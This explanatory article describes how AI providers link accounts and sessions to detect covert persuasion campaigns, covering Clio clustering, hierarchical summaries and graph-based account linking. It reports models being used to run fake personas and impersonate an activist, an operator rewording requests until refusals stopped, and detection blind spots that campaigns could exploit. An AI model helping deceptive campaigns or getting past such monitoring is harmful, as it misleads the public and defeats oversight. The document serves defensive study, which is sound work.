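# How AI providers link accounts and sessions to detect coordinated persuasion campaigns

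## What an AI provider can see of a persuasion campaign

An influence operation is an organised effort to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it or that it is coordinated. Governments, political movements and commercial agencies run such operations, mostly through fake profiles and fake news sites. Many now use commercial AI models to plan their work and to write and translate posts. Every covert influence network in Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) used generative AI in some form, if only for profile photos.

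AI providers such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude) look for accounts used in persuasion campaigns and close them. OpenAI began publishing reports on such cases in February 2024. The hard part is linking, which means concluding from evidence that separate conversations or accounts belong to one operator or campaign. Providers need linking because their simplest defence, a model that refuses bad requests, works poorly against persuasion.

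### Why refusing single requests is not enough

Suppose somebody asks a chatbot for ten short comments, in everyday language, complaining about electricity prices. The sender might be a campaigner at a consumer group who will post the best two under the group's name, or someone who manages a hundred fake profiles (a nurse, a retired welder, a student) and will post each comment from a different one. The two requests can be identical. Short political posts are legitimate, and these ten don't have to contain anything false or abusive. The deception is in who posts them, how often and under which names, all of which happens after the model has answered. Refusing such requests would deny the campaigner legitimate help, but answering them would also supply the fake profiles.

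OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes one set of accounts, probably run from China, that posed as ordinary Americans and asked the model for short comments blaming data centres for higher household electricity bills. The model wrote the comments, and profiles that were probably fake posted them on X beside links to genuine news stories. When the same accounts asked for insults aimed at a Chinese dissident, the model refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks.

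A request to translate a text or build a website can be innocent or contribute to abuse, depending on context. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) calls this a "gray zone" and places a meaningful share of all threat activity in it. The company therefore looks for patterns of behaviour across many interactions.

Refusing a request may not stop a persuasion campaign, even when the refusal is correct. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the builder of a commercial platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia. Claude refused several times, and the builder negotiated blander wording until the work could continue. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user with ties to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to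 edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

### Operators, accounts and clusters

A session is one conversation with a model, or one series of requests through its programming interface. An account is the registration a customer uses to hold sessions. The operator is the person or team running a campaign, however many accounts they use.

Providers borrow much of their vocabulary from social networks, especially the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour". Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, summarises it as coordinated efforts to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal, with fake accounts at the centre. The formal rule in Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* covers networks of deceptive accounts or pages controlled by the same person or people. Their behaviour counts as coordinated when false identities are central to the operation and the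 operators use adversarial methods to escape detection or look authentic. An older version also required that the operators mainly seek to manipulate public debate, but the current one does not. The rule applies whatever the content or ideology, so a network that posts only true statements can still break it.

One operator may use many accounts, and several operators may share one. Anthropic found that a single person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes a group developing a surveillance tool in which several people probably shared one ChatGPT account. It can also be hard to tie an account to a single campaign. The same report covers an account whose texts appeared on the outlets of two Iranian influence operations that outside researchers had treated as separate. One person may have been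 working for both, or the two operations may be less separate than they looked.

A cluster is a set of accounts or conversations that investigators group by shared signals. It may or may not match one operator. Anthropic, for example, groups four accounts under the label GTG-24015 because all four fed Russian state media, although a different person ran each.

### Four levels of observation

Suppose the manager of the hundred profiles wants one comment for each profile. He opens five accounts and sends two requests from each account, in separate sessions, each for ten comments.

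In a single request, the provider sees a prompt and an answer. This is enough to judge the text, and users occasionally incriminate themselves. According to OpenAI, one user in a Cambodian fraud network asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". In the electricity case, nothing looks wrong in any single request.

A session shows the order in which a user made requests. A Russian operation known as "Stop News" would paste in a long Russian text and ask for a video script, then a French translation, then a description and hashtags optimized for search engines. OpenAI could infer the purpose of the finished product from this sequence, but not from any single request. The manager's sessions contain one request each, so they reveal little about order.

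An account's history lets the provider compare sessions weeks apart and see what hours the customer works, which language he uses, and what else he asks for. The mix of tasks is often the most informative. In early 2025 OpenAI banned accounts that wrote short English comments attacking a Chinese dissident. Based on those comments alone, it might have attributed the accounts to "Spamouflage", a long-running pro-Chinese operation. But the accounts also wrote long anti-American articles in Spanish, which news sites in Latin America then published, some apparently for payment. That pointed to a different kind of operation. If the manager of the fake profiles also uses one of his accounts to draft their biographies, the provider can see this in that account's history.

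His ten requests appear together only when the provider looks at the whole group of accounts. Looking at the group can also reveal a division of labour. OpenAI describes a hacking case in which many Korean-language accounts were active in the same narrow time windows, each devoted to one technical job, such as converting browser extensions or configuring a private network. Most of these accounts would pass for specialised developers if viewed individually.

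Grouping accounts also risks flagging legitimate campaigns. When a regulator announces a price rise, twenty volunteers from a real consumer group may all ask an AI model to write similar comments in the same week. They are coordinated but deceive nobody. After finding a cluster, the provider still has to show that one operator is behind it and is hiding something.

Five kinds of signal go into that judgement:

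- Access data are the traces of registering and logging in, such as an email address, a phone number, a network address or the use of a virtual private network (VPN) to disguise a location.
- Behaviour covers working hours, batch sizes and the order in which tasks follow one another.
- Content means the themes, names, languages and personas that recur in prompts and answers.
- Prompt templates are the fixed parts of prompts that an operator reuses while topics, names or hashtags change.
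- Evidence from outside the service includes published posts that match a model's output, and tips from other companies or researchers.

Operators can disguise some of these signals more easily than others. The Iranian users in Anthropic's report got around a national block with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but then repeatedly named their locations, institutions and roles in conversation with Claude. A provider can compare current activity with past activity only if it still holds the records.

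### The provider's view and the social network's

OpenAI places AI companies between upstream services, such as email and internet providers, and downstream platforms, where the finished material appears. Anthropic likewise says it sits at the production stage, where it may catch an operation while its makers are still putting it together.

A provider can sometimes see how a campaign is planned, which a social network can't see from the posts. The accounts behind the data-centre comments also used ChatGPT to polish internal work reports, so OpenAI could read the team's thinking about Facebook. The reports described building profiles with believable daily lives, having them interact so that support looked organic, keeping backup accounts, and separating the activity of different accounts so that the platform would not notice coordination.

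The operator's own documents may be unreliable, because a firm that sells influence has reason to exaggerate. The Malaysian platform's control panels recorded millions of views and likes for one senior official's account, but Anthropic could not verify the figures.

A provider cannot directly see what happens to text after the operator copies it out. It can search the open web for matching posts, with mixed results. Anthropic found videos from the Bangladeshi operation on several platforms but could not identify all the channels that carried its output. In the 2025 surveillance case, OpenAI found none of the group's comments online.

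A social network, by contrast, can see profiles, followers, advertising payments and the timing of posts, but it usually has to infer the planning. Meta removed a network run from Israel with 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts. Many were automated profiles that posted AI-written comments under the network's main pages to make those pages look popular. Meta could count about 248,000 accounts following the network on Instagram and roughly $100 in advertising. The AI company whose API the operators used would have had their requests for comments, but could not have found those totals in its own records.

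An operation's reach depends little on the text it posts. OpenAI compared posts that one Russian-linked operation had generated in the same batch and found that some drew tens of thousands of views and others almost none. Much of the difference seems to have come from the popularity of the posting account, which a provider does not see when it answers the request.

### The Breakout Scale

To compare operations, providers mostly use a scale that Nimmo (2020) designed in *The Breakout Scale* for researchers who study live operations. It measures how far an operation's messages travel, because outsiders cannot readily measure whether the operation changed minds. A "breakout" occurs when people outside the operation carry a message from the community where the operators planted it to a new audience.

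| Category | Condition | Example from Nimmo |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, no breakout | A Polish Twitter campaign of 2017 that produced 15,000 tweets in minutes and died within a couple of hours |
| Two | One platform with breakout, or several platforms without | Spamouflage in 2019, whose posts drew reactions only from its own network |
| Three | Several platforms, with breakout on several | The "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory before the press reported it |
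| Four | Mainstream media repeat the message | A fake Iranian story about Qatar's World Cup that Reuters briefly reported |
| Five | A celebrity or politician repeats it | The musician Roger Waters calling Syria's White Helmets rescue group fake |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | The leak of Democratic Party emails in 2016, after which the party's chair resigned |

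An operation's rating applies to one moment and can later rise or fall. It also doesn't measure effect. In May 2016, Russian operators covertly called two opposing rallies in Houston and encouraged people to bring guns, which puts the operation in Category Six, but fewer than a dozen people came to one side and about 60 to the other.

Ratings depend on what happens after publication, which AI providers see least clearly. OpenAI first put Stop News in Category Three, largely because the operation seemed to have partnerships with British websites. It revised the rating after the French agency VIGINUM and other researchers showed that the partnerships were probably fictional and that the operators had exploited technical flaws to place material on those sites. Providers also apply the categories loosely. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because it appeared on several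 platforms, but reported no evidence of an audience beyond the accounts that posted its content. By Nimmo's wording, that is Category Two unless some of those accounts belonged to outsiders.

*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* raises a deeper objection. It argues that the scale suits campaigns that seek to go viral but is a poor fit for those that aim to build relationships or settle into a community. One operation that Anthropic rated Category Two used Claude to impersonate a real activist in live conversations with his contacts, for whom the number of platforms hardly matters.

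### What providers publish and what they leave out

Most public evidence about linking comes from the providers' own reports, and the providers choose the cases. Anthropic says its examples "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has identified. Meta says its threat reports do not cover all its enforcement. OpenAI calls its study of users with apparent links to the Chinese government a "limited snapshot". A provider may also have a stake in a case it reports. For example, one of the two campaigns in OpenAI's June 2026 report appears to have targeted OpenAI itself.

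None of these reports gives a miss rate, the share of operations that a provider fails to detect. To calculate one, a company would need to know how many operations exist, and nobody does. OpenAI had reported on more than 40 networks by October 2025, including scams and hacking, but how many it missed is unknown. Meta's assessment that behavioural detection still works against AI-assisted operations is likewise based on the networks that Meta caught. A published case can show that a method of linking worked once, but not how often the method fails or how many innocent customers it wrongly links to an operation.

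Outside tips hint at what internal monitoring can miss. Anthropic identified a Russian-run propaganda account in the Central African Republic after a tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner. After OpenAI shared a lead, Anthropic began the inquiry that uncovered a Kenyan tweet operation.

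## Clio and hierarchical summaries: searching large numbers of conversations for patterns

In April 2025 Anthropic reported in *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) that a commercial service had used Claude to run more than a hundred fake political personas on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. According to the report, the operator gave each persona a political alignment, and Claude decided whether the persona should like, share, comment on or ignore other users' posts. Claude also wrote the comments in suitable languages, drafted prompts for image generators and evaluated the resulting images. The Hacker News (2025), citing Anthropic's longer account, reported that the operator stored the personas as structured records in JSON, a common data format, to keep each one consistent across platforms. It also reported that the service had run at least four distinct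 campaigns.

The personas engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts. None of their posts went viral, but the operator seems to have preferred long-term contact and moderate opinions to virality. Anthropic thought the narratives resembled those of state-backed campaigns but could not confirm a link to any state.

Many of these requests must have looked even more ordinary than a request for comments about electricity prices. When a model picks one of four reactions to a post, its answer contains nothing that a content filter would flag.

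Anthropic says that Clio, hierarchical summarisation and classifiers helped it detect and investigate this case and three unrelated ones, but it doesn't say what each tool contributed. Classifiers are models that check prompts and answers for harm, mostly one exchange at a time. Clio and hierarchical summarisation both condense conversations into short descriptions and then look for patterns in those descriptions, but Clio compares many users while hierarchical summarisation usually examines one.

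### How Clio groups conversations

Clio stands for "Claude insights and observations". Anthropic built it to learn what people use Claude for without having staff read their conversations, and to find kinds of misuse nobody had thought to look for. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes the method in enough detail for others to copy most of it.

Clio starts from a sample of conversations. A small, cheap model reads each one and answers a fixed question about it, such as what the user wants overall. The answer can be at most two sentences, and the model's instructions forbid personal details and proper nouns. A request from the manager of the hundred fake profiles might become "The user asked for short, informal comments complaining about electricity prices."

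A second model turns each description into a vector, here a list of 768 numbers. Descriptions with similar meanings get similar vectors, so "complaints about power bills" ends up close to "comments on electricity costs" even though they have no important words in common.

An algorithm called k-means then sorts the vectors into k groups, where k is chosen by the analyst. The algorithm places k centres among the vectors, assigns each vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The goal is to minimise the sum of ‖xᵢ − μ₍ᵢ₎‖² over all conversations, where xᵢ is the vector for conversation i and μ₍ᵢ₎ is the centre of its group. Every conversation is put in exactly one group, even if it fits none of them well.

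A larger model receives 50 random descriptions from inside each group and 50 of the nearest ones from outside it. It then writes a two-sentence summary and a name of at most ten words that sets the group apart. In research use, Clio drops any group with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any remaining summaries that contain private information.

A large run can produce thousands of groups, so a model also proposes broader categories, assigns each group to one of them, and repeats the process until the top level has only a few dozen categories. Analysts can browse this hierarchy as a tree or a map and colour it by language, growth or other attributes. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81.

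In September 2024 Anthropic used this method to find a network of automated accounts that were generating keywords for search engine optimisation, which helps websites rank higher in search results. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but on Clio's map the network appeared as an "island", a group of accounts that asked for almost nothing else, Anthropic staff told Platformer (*How Claude uses AI to identify new threats*). Tamkin and colleagues also describe a set of accounts that used one elaborate prompt structure for sexual role-play, and several accounts that resold access to Claude. Anthropic doesn't usually close an account over a single explicit conversation, but it removed the role-play accounts because they were coordinated.

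Several of these networks varied their text enough to evade exact template matching, which providers also use, but Clio still grouped them by meaning. None of the three was an influence operation, however, and the first two each generated a large cluster of similar requests, the kind of pattern Clio is best at finding.

### Tests of the grouping

Tamkin and colleagues tested the whole process on conversations whose topics they already knew. They had Claude write 19,476 of them, in 15 languages, across 20 broad categories such as financial planning. Clio described and grouped the conversations without seeing the categories, then assigned each group to the category that fitted best. It put 94% of conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy was above 92% in every language.

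On a second set, with 19,488 conversations about harmful subjects in 18 categories, accuracy fell to 84%. The Clio paper attributes some of the drop to Claude's evasiveness about such material, which probably made both the test data and the descriptions worse. Some of the categories also overlapped.

Staff also checked individual steps by hand. They judged 96% of 200 descriptions of real conversations accurate, and found that about 3% of the conversations in a typical group did not clearly belong there. The inaccurate descriptions were mostly of long conversations with several topics, where the model left out some requests. It tended to keep the most harmful requests, which helps an investigator only if at least one request looks harmful by itself.

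All these figures measure whether Clio gets the topic right, not whether it can identify who is behind the conversations. None of the tests planted a covert campaign in ordinary traffic to see whether Clio would find it, so the 94% is not a detection rate for influence operations.

The privacy audit used 5,000 real conversations. A model scored text from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody), with 3 or more counting as acceptable. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with about 1.5% of the short descriptions. Almost all the group summaries scored 5, and the rest scored 4. The scoring model was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples.

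Those results date from 2024. Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights in August 2026, after a pilot in which three outside research teams each used it to study about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a new privacy test, in which specialists at Imperial College London had two weeks to identify users from the published groups. They identified nobody but linked one group to a popular open-source project through distinctive phrases in its description.

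The appendix also describes the groups more cautiously. Two runs on the same data produce different groups. Each conversation gets only one group, though roughly 10% of conversations on Claude's website cover several topics. The published accuracy figures apply to questions about topic, so researchers should not cite them for questions about how Claude or its users behave.

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) question the privacy results. In *CLIOPATRA*, they built a local copy of Clio and showed that an outsider who plants conversations in the data can sometimes recover private details about someone else from the summaries. Their targets were invented medical chats. In one series of tests with Claude models, they extracted the diagnosis from about a quarter of the targets in a pool of 1,000 chats and from 2% in a pool of 100,000. They left out Clio's final privacy check in these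 runs, but found in separate tests that such checks missed major leaks.

Anthropic considers the attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward, because the planted conversations would have to be picked in a random sample of a huge volume of traffic and then pass human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the Imperial test did not cover this kind of attacker, and that only formal guarantees would be enough. *Urania* (2025) describes a similar pipeline with a formal guarantee called differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one person's data can change the output.

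### Summaries of summaries

Anthropic developed hierarchical summarisation for a different product, a version of Claude released in October 2024 that could operate a computer by clicking and typing. A request to click a button on a website could come from a developer testing the site or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A classifier that gives each click a harm score loses the information needed to tell the two cases apart.

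*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage solution. A model first condenses each interaction into a few hundred tokens (word fragments) covering what the user wanted, what happened in the real world and which languages appeared. The original interaction may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens and include images. The summaries are short enough that a model can then read hundreds of them together and write a report on the overall pattern of use, with a harm rating and citations to representative interactions. The report usually covers a single user.

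Suppose the manager of the hundred fake profiles does some of his work in five sessions on one account. The requests below are invented, and the last column shows the group Clio might assign each one to.

| Session | Request | Possible Clio group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A table of forty people with names, ages, jobs, towns and opinions on energy | Build tables and spreadsheets |
| 2 | Three comments on a news story about electricity bills, in the voice of a tired nurse | Write social media comments |
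| 3 | A Spanish translation of three short comments | Translate short texts |
| 4 | Thirty posts sorted into "like", "share", "comment" and "ignore" | Classify text |
| 5 | A calendar that spreads sixty short texts over two weeks | Plan publishing schedules |

Each session on its own would look like office work. A model that reads all five summaries could report that the user keeps a list of invented people, writes political comments in the voice of at least one of them, chooses posts to react to and schedules a large number of short texts. It could flag a possible network of fake personas and cite sessions 1 and 4. The user might still be a novelist, or a teacher preparing a class on online manipulation, so a person has to read the cited sessions.

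In Anthropic's procedure, a reviewer who agrees with the report's suspicion reads the cited prompts and a random sample of the user's other prompts. The model chose the citations, so a reviewer who read only those would see little besides the evidence for the model's conclusion.

Staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals and rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to judge harm. Sessions are linked in the reports on whole users, which Sumers and colleagues call highly reliable in practice but give no figures for. Apart from activity by known testers, the worst misuse they found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. The model also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although its instructions had not specifically listed them.

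If the manager runs the same five sessions through five accounts, the method loses most of its power because each report covers only one ordinary request. Clio looks across accounts, but it groups conversations by what they ask for, so it might put the five sessions in five different groups, among other people's spreadsheet and translation requests. To connect them, the provider needs either another reason to suspect that the accounts are linked, such as shared access data, or a monitor that pools requests across accounts, which researchers have begun to test.

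### From a group to the accounts in it

The privacy steps that make Clio suitable for research would also hide many covert campaigns from investigators. A group made up of one operator's five accounts is a valuable lead, but the research version of Clio discards it because it contains too few people.

Anthropic therefore runs Clio differently for safety work. Tamkin and colleagues explain that these runs drop the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and that staff can trace results back to individual accounts. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* tells users the same and calls this a different version of the system.

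Anthropic can trace a group back to accounts only if each description carries an identifier that links to the original conversation, and from there to an account. Anthropic must also still have the conversation for anyone to read it. Safety runs cover Claude's website and some of the traffic through Anthropic's own API. They exclude certain customers, including trusted organisations whose agreements bar Anthropic from keeping their conversations.

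Only a small number of authorised staff have access. When a group of conversations looks suspicious, designated members of Anthropic's Trust and Safety team may use a secure environment to read those flagged for violations and decide whether to close accounts. According to Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), a post published with the paper, a group named "generate misleading content for campaign fundraising emails" could start such a review. At that time, the company took no automatic action based on Clio's output.

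Research runs sometimes turn up misuse too. Anthropic then passes the aggregated data to its Safeguards team, which gets a topic to look for but no list of accounts.

Human review is necessary because similar topics are weak evidence that accounts are under common control. Clio may well put the consumer group's twenty volunteers in the same cluster as the manager, since they all ask for the same kind of comment. The cluster's name can also bias a reviewer. Clio's instructions tell the naming model to be specific about harmful subjects and, when it builds the hierarchy, to slightly prefer names that clearly describe harm. Anthropic now warns that names and descriptions sometimes "assume the worst", giving the example of a correct answer without caveats being labeled "overconfidence". A reviewer who trusted the label without reading the conversations could close the volunteers' accounts along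 with the manager's.

One obvious objection is that a company that can trace an anonymous pattern to a named customer has built a surveillance tool. Platformer pointed out that another firm could use similar technology for advertising or persuasion, with fewer safeguards. The technical anonymity applies only to Anthropic's research version. The safety version protects users with rules about who may look and why. Sumers and colleagues likewise don't treat summaries as anonymous, and the same access rules cover the summaries and the original conversations.

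### What the summaries lose

A two-sentence description records the task but omits most of the conversation's wording. That wording often contains the best evidence that two accounts belong together, such as a misspelt hashtag, the name of an obscure news site, or an instruction copied from one session to the next. Clio's standard instructions are to leave out all proper nouns, so requests to attack two different mayors can produce the same description. Investigators can recover the names from the original conversations, but only after something in the descriptions has led them to those conversations.

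The Imperial team linked a group to a software project because some of the project's phrasing had survived in the description. Anthropic plans to make descriptions in future research releases less likely to carry over distinctive phrases, and to raise the minimum group sizes substantially. Both changes protect users, but in a safety run they would remove clues that help link accounts.

Grouping can also hide small campaigns. Suppose a provider sorts a million conversations into 1,000 groups, averaging 1,000 conversations each, and 50 of the million belong to one covert campaign. Even if all 50 land in the same average-sized group, they make up only 5% of it. The model that names the group is given 50 random descriptions, of which two or three would come from the campaign, so the name will describe the other 95% of the group.

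More groups would help, because each would be smaller, but analysts would have more to inspect and k-means might split the campaign between several. Tamkin and colleagues keep their number of groups secret, since a campaign's operator could use it to work out how much coordinated activity could run without showing up as its own group. They say that Clio isn't useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse and can't prove that a pattern is absent. It may also fail to detect misuse spread subtly across requests to different models. Differential privacy like that in *Urania* would suit this search poorly, because limiting each person's effect on the output also limits how visible a handful of accounts can be.

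Providers are more likely to find the campaign if they narrow the data first. Clio has an optional screening step in which a model answers a yes-or-no question about each conversation. If 2% of the million conversations concern politics, keeping only those leaves 20,000. Sorting them into 1,000 groups gives an average of 20 per group, so the campaign's 50 conversations could fill two or three groups of their own. However, screening by topic would miss the table, the translation and the calendar in the manager's five sessions if nothing in them mentioned politics.

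Anthropic used this screening in the months before the 2024 US election to check whether each conversation related even loosely to American politics or voting. Many of the resulting groups were harmless, such as explanations of how the political system works. Staff examined other groups more closely, often by running Clio again and reading some of the conversations. Most of the election-related activity they removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which Anthropic's rules prohibited whether or not anyone used a false name.

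## Two account clusters traced to China: grouping accounts by access and behaviour

In June 2026 OpenAI described two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that it had closed, both probably run from China. One, which OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon", produced the comments about data centres and electricity bills. The other, "Tech and Tariffs", produced short comments and political cartoons against American tariffs and technology policy. The activity dated from late 2025 and early 2026, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese propagandists stoking dissent over Trump tariffs and data centres, OpenAI says*, and seems to have had little or no effect. The Chinese embassy in Washington told the paper that it was not familiar with OpenAI's research and opposed "groundless attacks or smears".

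OpenAI does not say how many accounts were in either cluster or how it decided which accounts belonged together. Its October 2026 report on operations from Russia and Iran also left out the number of accounts, as CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* noted. But the June report describes in some detail what the users did.

| Evidence | Data Center Bandwagon | Tech and Tariffs | Mainly helps to |
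|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt language | Simplified Chinese | Simplified Chinese | Locate the users |
| Output language | English and Chinese | English and Chinese, some Italian and Japanese | Identify the audience |
| Access | VPNs | VPNs | Locate the users |
| Working hours | Beijing business hours | OpenAI gives none | Locate the users |
| Invented identities | Americans of various backgrounds, Chinese immigrants in the US | Fake-looking X profiles that posted the output | Show deception |
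| Repeated instructions | Blame data centres for rising power prices | Show Trump but nothing Chinese; write comments in bulk | Link accounts |
| Work reports | Strategy for Facebook, avoiding detection | Edited with ChatGPT; OpenAI gives few details | Identify the operator, link accounts |
| Automation | Code for logging in and managing interactions on several platforms | Concept for a system to monitor public opinion | Show the operator's role |

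The "Data Center Bandwagon" users worked on a narrow subject, asking for comments and for comic strips about capacity auctions, in which a grid operator pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. They also wrote for Chinese people abroad. Posing as immigrants, students, mothers and clerks in the United States, they drafted messages to a YouTuber that encouraged a former Chinese police officer to speak about American policy failures. Some of their requests were clerical, such as extracting usernames or adding links to a worksheet.

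The "Tech and Tariffs" users often asked for a fixed number of comments with a low character limit and a colloquial tone. They specified that the cartoons should show President Trump but not China or its leader, Xi Jinping.

### Placing an account and linking it to others

The prompt language, VPN use and working hours suggest where the users were, but they are weak evidence that any two accounts are connected. OpenAI does not allow access to its models from China, so people there typically need a VPN. A student in Chengdu who wants help with an English essay might write her prompt in Simplified Chinese, ask for a reply in English and connect through a VPN during the day, Beijing time. Unrelated students doing this would share all of these traits with each other and with both clusters.

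At an online event later in June, OpenAI (2026) said that the "Data Center Bandwagon" users were active during Beijing business hours, when most Americans are asleep. A VPN hides a user's network address but not when they are active. In summer, 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. in Beijing is 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. in New York, which is an unusual schedule for someone claiming to be an ordinary American.

OpenAI had used the same signal in a February 2026 case it named "Silver Lining Playbook", which looked more like recruitment by an intelligence service than an influence operation. The users of a small set of accounts, mostly active during mainland Chinese business hours, drafted emails inviting American officials and policy analysts to paid consultations. The supposed senders worked for Nimbus Hub Consulting, a Hong Kong company. Hong Kong and Beijing share a time zone, so the hours could not show whether the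 users were in Hong Kong or on the mainland. A better clue was that they wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese characters, while people in Hong Kong typically use Traditional ones.

The invented firm, rather than the hours or the characters, ties the "Silver Lining Playbook" accounts together, since few unrelated customers would draft emails for the same obscure consultancy. Unusual instructions could have linked accounts in the June clusters in a similar way. Many people ask for comments about electricity prices, but far fewer ask for a cartoon with Trump in it and nothing Chinese, so several accounts that do may be following one brief. Accounts could also be linked if the same set of fake profiles posts their output.

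A provider can be fairly confident that some accounts belong together without knowing who runs them. Work reports suggested that the "Data Center Bandwagon" users belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. The "Tech and Tariffs" users wrote like people in China's public security system, asking for risk assessments of protests, petitions and police incidents. One of them called his profiles a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. OpenAI could not establish which institution they worked for. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) likewise reported a link to a government contractor for the data-centre campaign and no direct attribution for the other.

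The accounts in one operation can also be in different countries. In "Trolling Stone", another case in OpenAI's February report, users in Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, and probably also in Argentina and Kazakhstan, wrote Spanish-language material about the arrest in Argentina of an alleged Russian cult leader. The user in Pakistan prompted in English, and the others mainly in Russian. Grouping them by language or location would have split the operation. They shared an unusual cause, a set of Facebook pages and the instructions they passed around. The user in Pakistan asked ChatGPT to help carry out instructions for running the operation, which included making 20 posts a day from each fake profile. A Russian-speaking user asked it to translate another set of instructions into English, apparently for a colleague of the user in Pakistan.

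### Accounts as a graph

Providers do not publish their algorithms for grouping accounts. The standard technique treats the accounts as a graph, though OpenAI's may differ.

The analyst treats each account as a node in a graph and draws a line, called an edge, between any two accounts that share a signal. Each edge has a weight that reflects how unlikely the coincidence would be. A phone number that only two accounts have ever used produces a heavy edge. A VPN exit, the server through which a VPN's customers reach the open internet, produces a very light one if ten thousand people use it. The analyst then deletes every edge whose weight is below some threshold. Any group of accounts still connected, directly or through other accounts, is a candidate cluster.

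Take the manager of the hundred fake profiles and his five accounts. Suppose he registered accounts 1 and 2 with the same phone number, pasted the same table of invented people into 2 and 3, paid for 3 and 4 with one card, and used 4 and 5 from one home connection. Accounts 1 and 5 share nothing, yet the graph puts them in the same group. To keep five accounts fully apart he must avoid such slips in all ten pairs, and with a hundred accounts there are 4,950 pairs. (Researchers have also studied the extreme case, in which accounts share no usable signal, with mathematical proofs.)

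One way to set the weights is to use likelihood ratios. The likelihood ratio of a signal is the probability of seeing it if two accounts have the same operator, divided by the probability of seeing it if they don't:

LR = P(signal | same operator) ÷ P(signal | different operators)

A ratio of 1 means that the signal is useless, and a ratio of 100 means that it multiplies the odds of a common operator by 100. For three signals, Bayes' rule gives:

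odds afterwards = odds beforehand × LR₁ × LR₂ × LR₃

The multiplication is valid only if the signals are independent, both among accounts with the same operator and among accounts with different operators. In practice, the signals are often correlated.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A provider has confirmed that one account belongs to an operation in mainland China. Of the provider's 50,000 other accounts that write political comments, 50 belong to the same operator. An account picked at random from the 50,000 therefore has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being one of the 50, or odds of 1 to 999.

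The provider picks an account and finds that it shares three signals with the confirmed account. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that all the operator's accounts have these signals.

| Signal | Operator's accounts | Unrelated accounts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts in Simplified Chinese | 100% | 5% | 20 |
| Connects through a VPN | 100% | 10% | 10 |
| Works in Beijing business hours | 100% | 5% | 20 |

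Multiplying the three ratios gives 20 × 10 × 20 = 4,000. This raises the odds from 1:999 to about 4:1, a probability of about 80%.

Multiplying the ratios for the three signals is wrong here because the signals have a common cause. Suppose that 4% of the unrelated accounts belong to ordinary people in mainland China, who write Simplified Chinese, need a VPN and use the model during the Beijing working day. Then 1 in 25 unrelated accounts shows all three signals, not the 1 in 4,000 that the multiplication assumed. The correct ratio for the combination is 1 ÷ 0.04 = 25, so the odds are 25 to 999 and the probability is 2.4%. Counting the accounts gives the same answer, because 4% of the 49,950 unrelated accounts is 1,998, and the operator's 50 accounts are 2.4% of the 2,048 that show all three signals.

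To distinguish the operator's accounts from those of unrelated users, the provider needs a signal with a different cause. Suppose that 30 of the operator's 50 accounts have asked for cartoons that show Trump and nothing Chinese, while only 1 in 2,000 of the unrelated Chinese users has. A search for all four signals returns those 30 accounts and about one unrelated user's, so each account on the list has a roughly 97% probability of belonging to the operator. The search misses the operator's other 20 accounts.

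When OpenAI investigators searched the internet in the past for anything resembling the Spamouflage operation, perhaps 99% of what they found was irrelevant. AI agents now search from a rough description, and other agents discard false hits before a person looks at the rest. The investigator then has to consider competing explanations, especially that the user is commenting from their own country for their own reasons. Colleagues check the evidence before the company acts, and some investigations stop halfway because they find the activity is legitimate.

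### How strangers end up in one cluster

A graph can also group unrelated accounts when most of its edges are right, because membership passes along a chain. The consumer group's twenty volunteers work in one office, so their accounts share a network address. One of them uses a cheap VPN at home and happens to share an exit address with the manager of the fake profiles. If both kinds of edge pass the threshold, the volunteers' twenty accounts and the manager's five become one cluster of 25. All of them are used to write short comments about electricity prices, so a reviewer who looks only at the content won't notice the mistake.

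Long chains are especially unreliable. If each link has a 90% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, a chain of seven links has only a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of being right throughout. False links also multiply as the number of accounts grows. The 50,000 accounts in the worked example form about 1.25 billion pairs, so a test that wrongly links one unrelated pair in a million still produces about 1,250 false links. If the test wrongly links one pair in 50,000, the average account has one false link. A classic result on random graphs is that a single giant group starts to form once this average rises above one.

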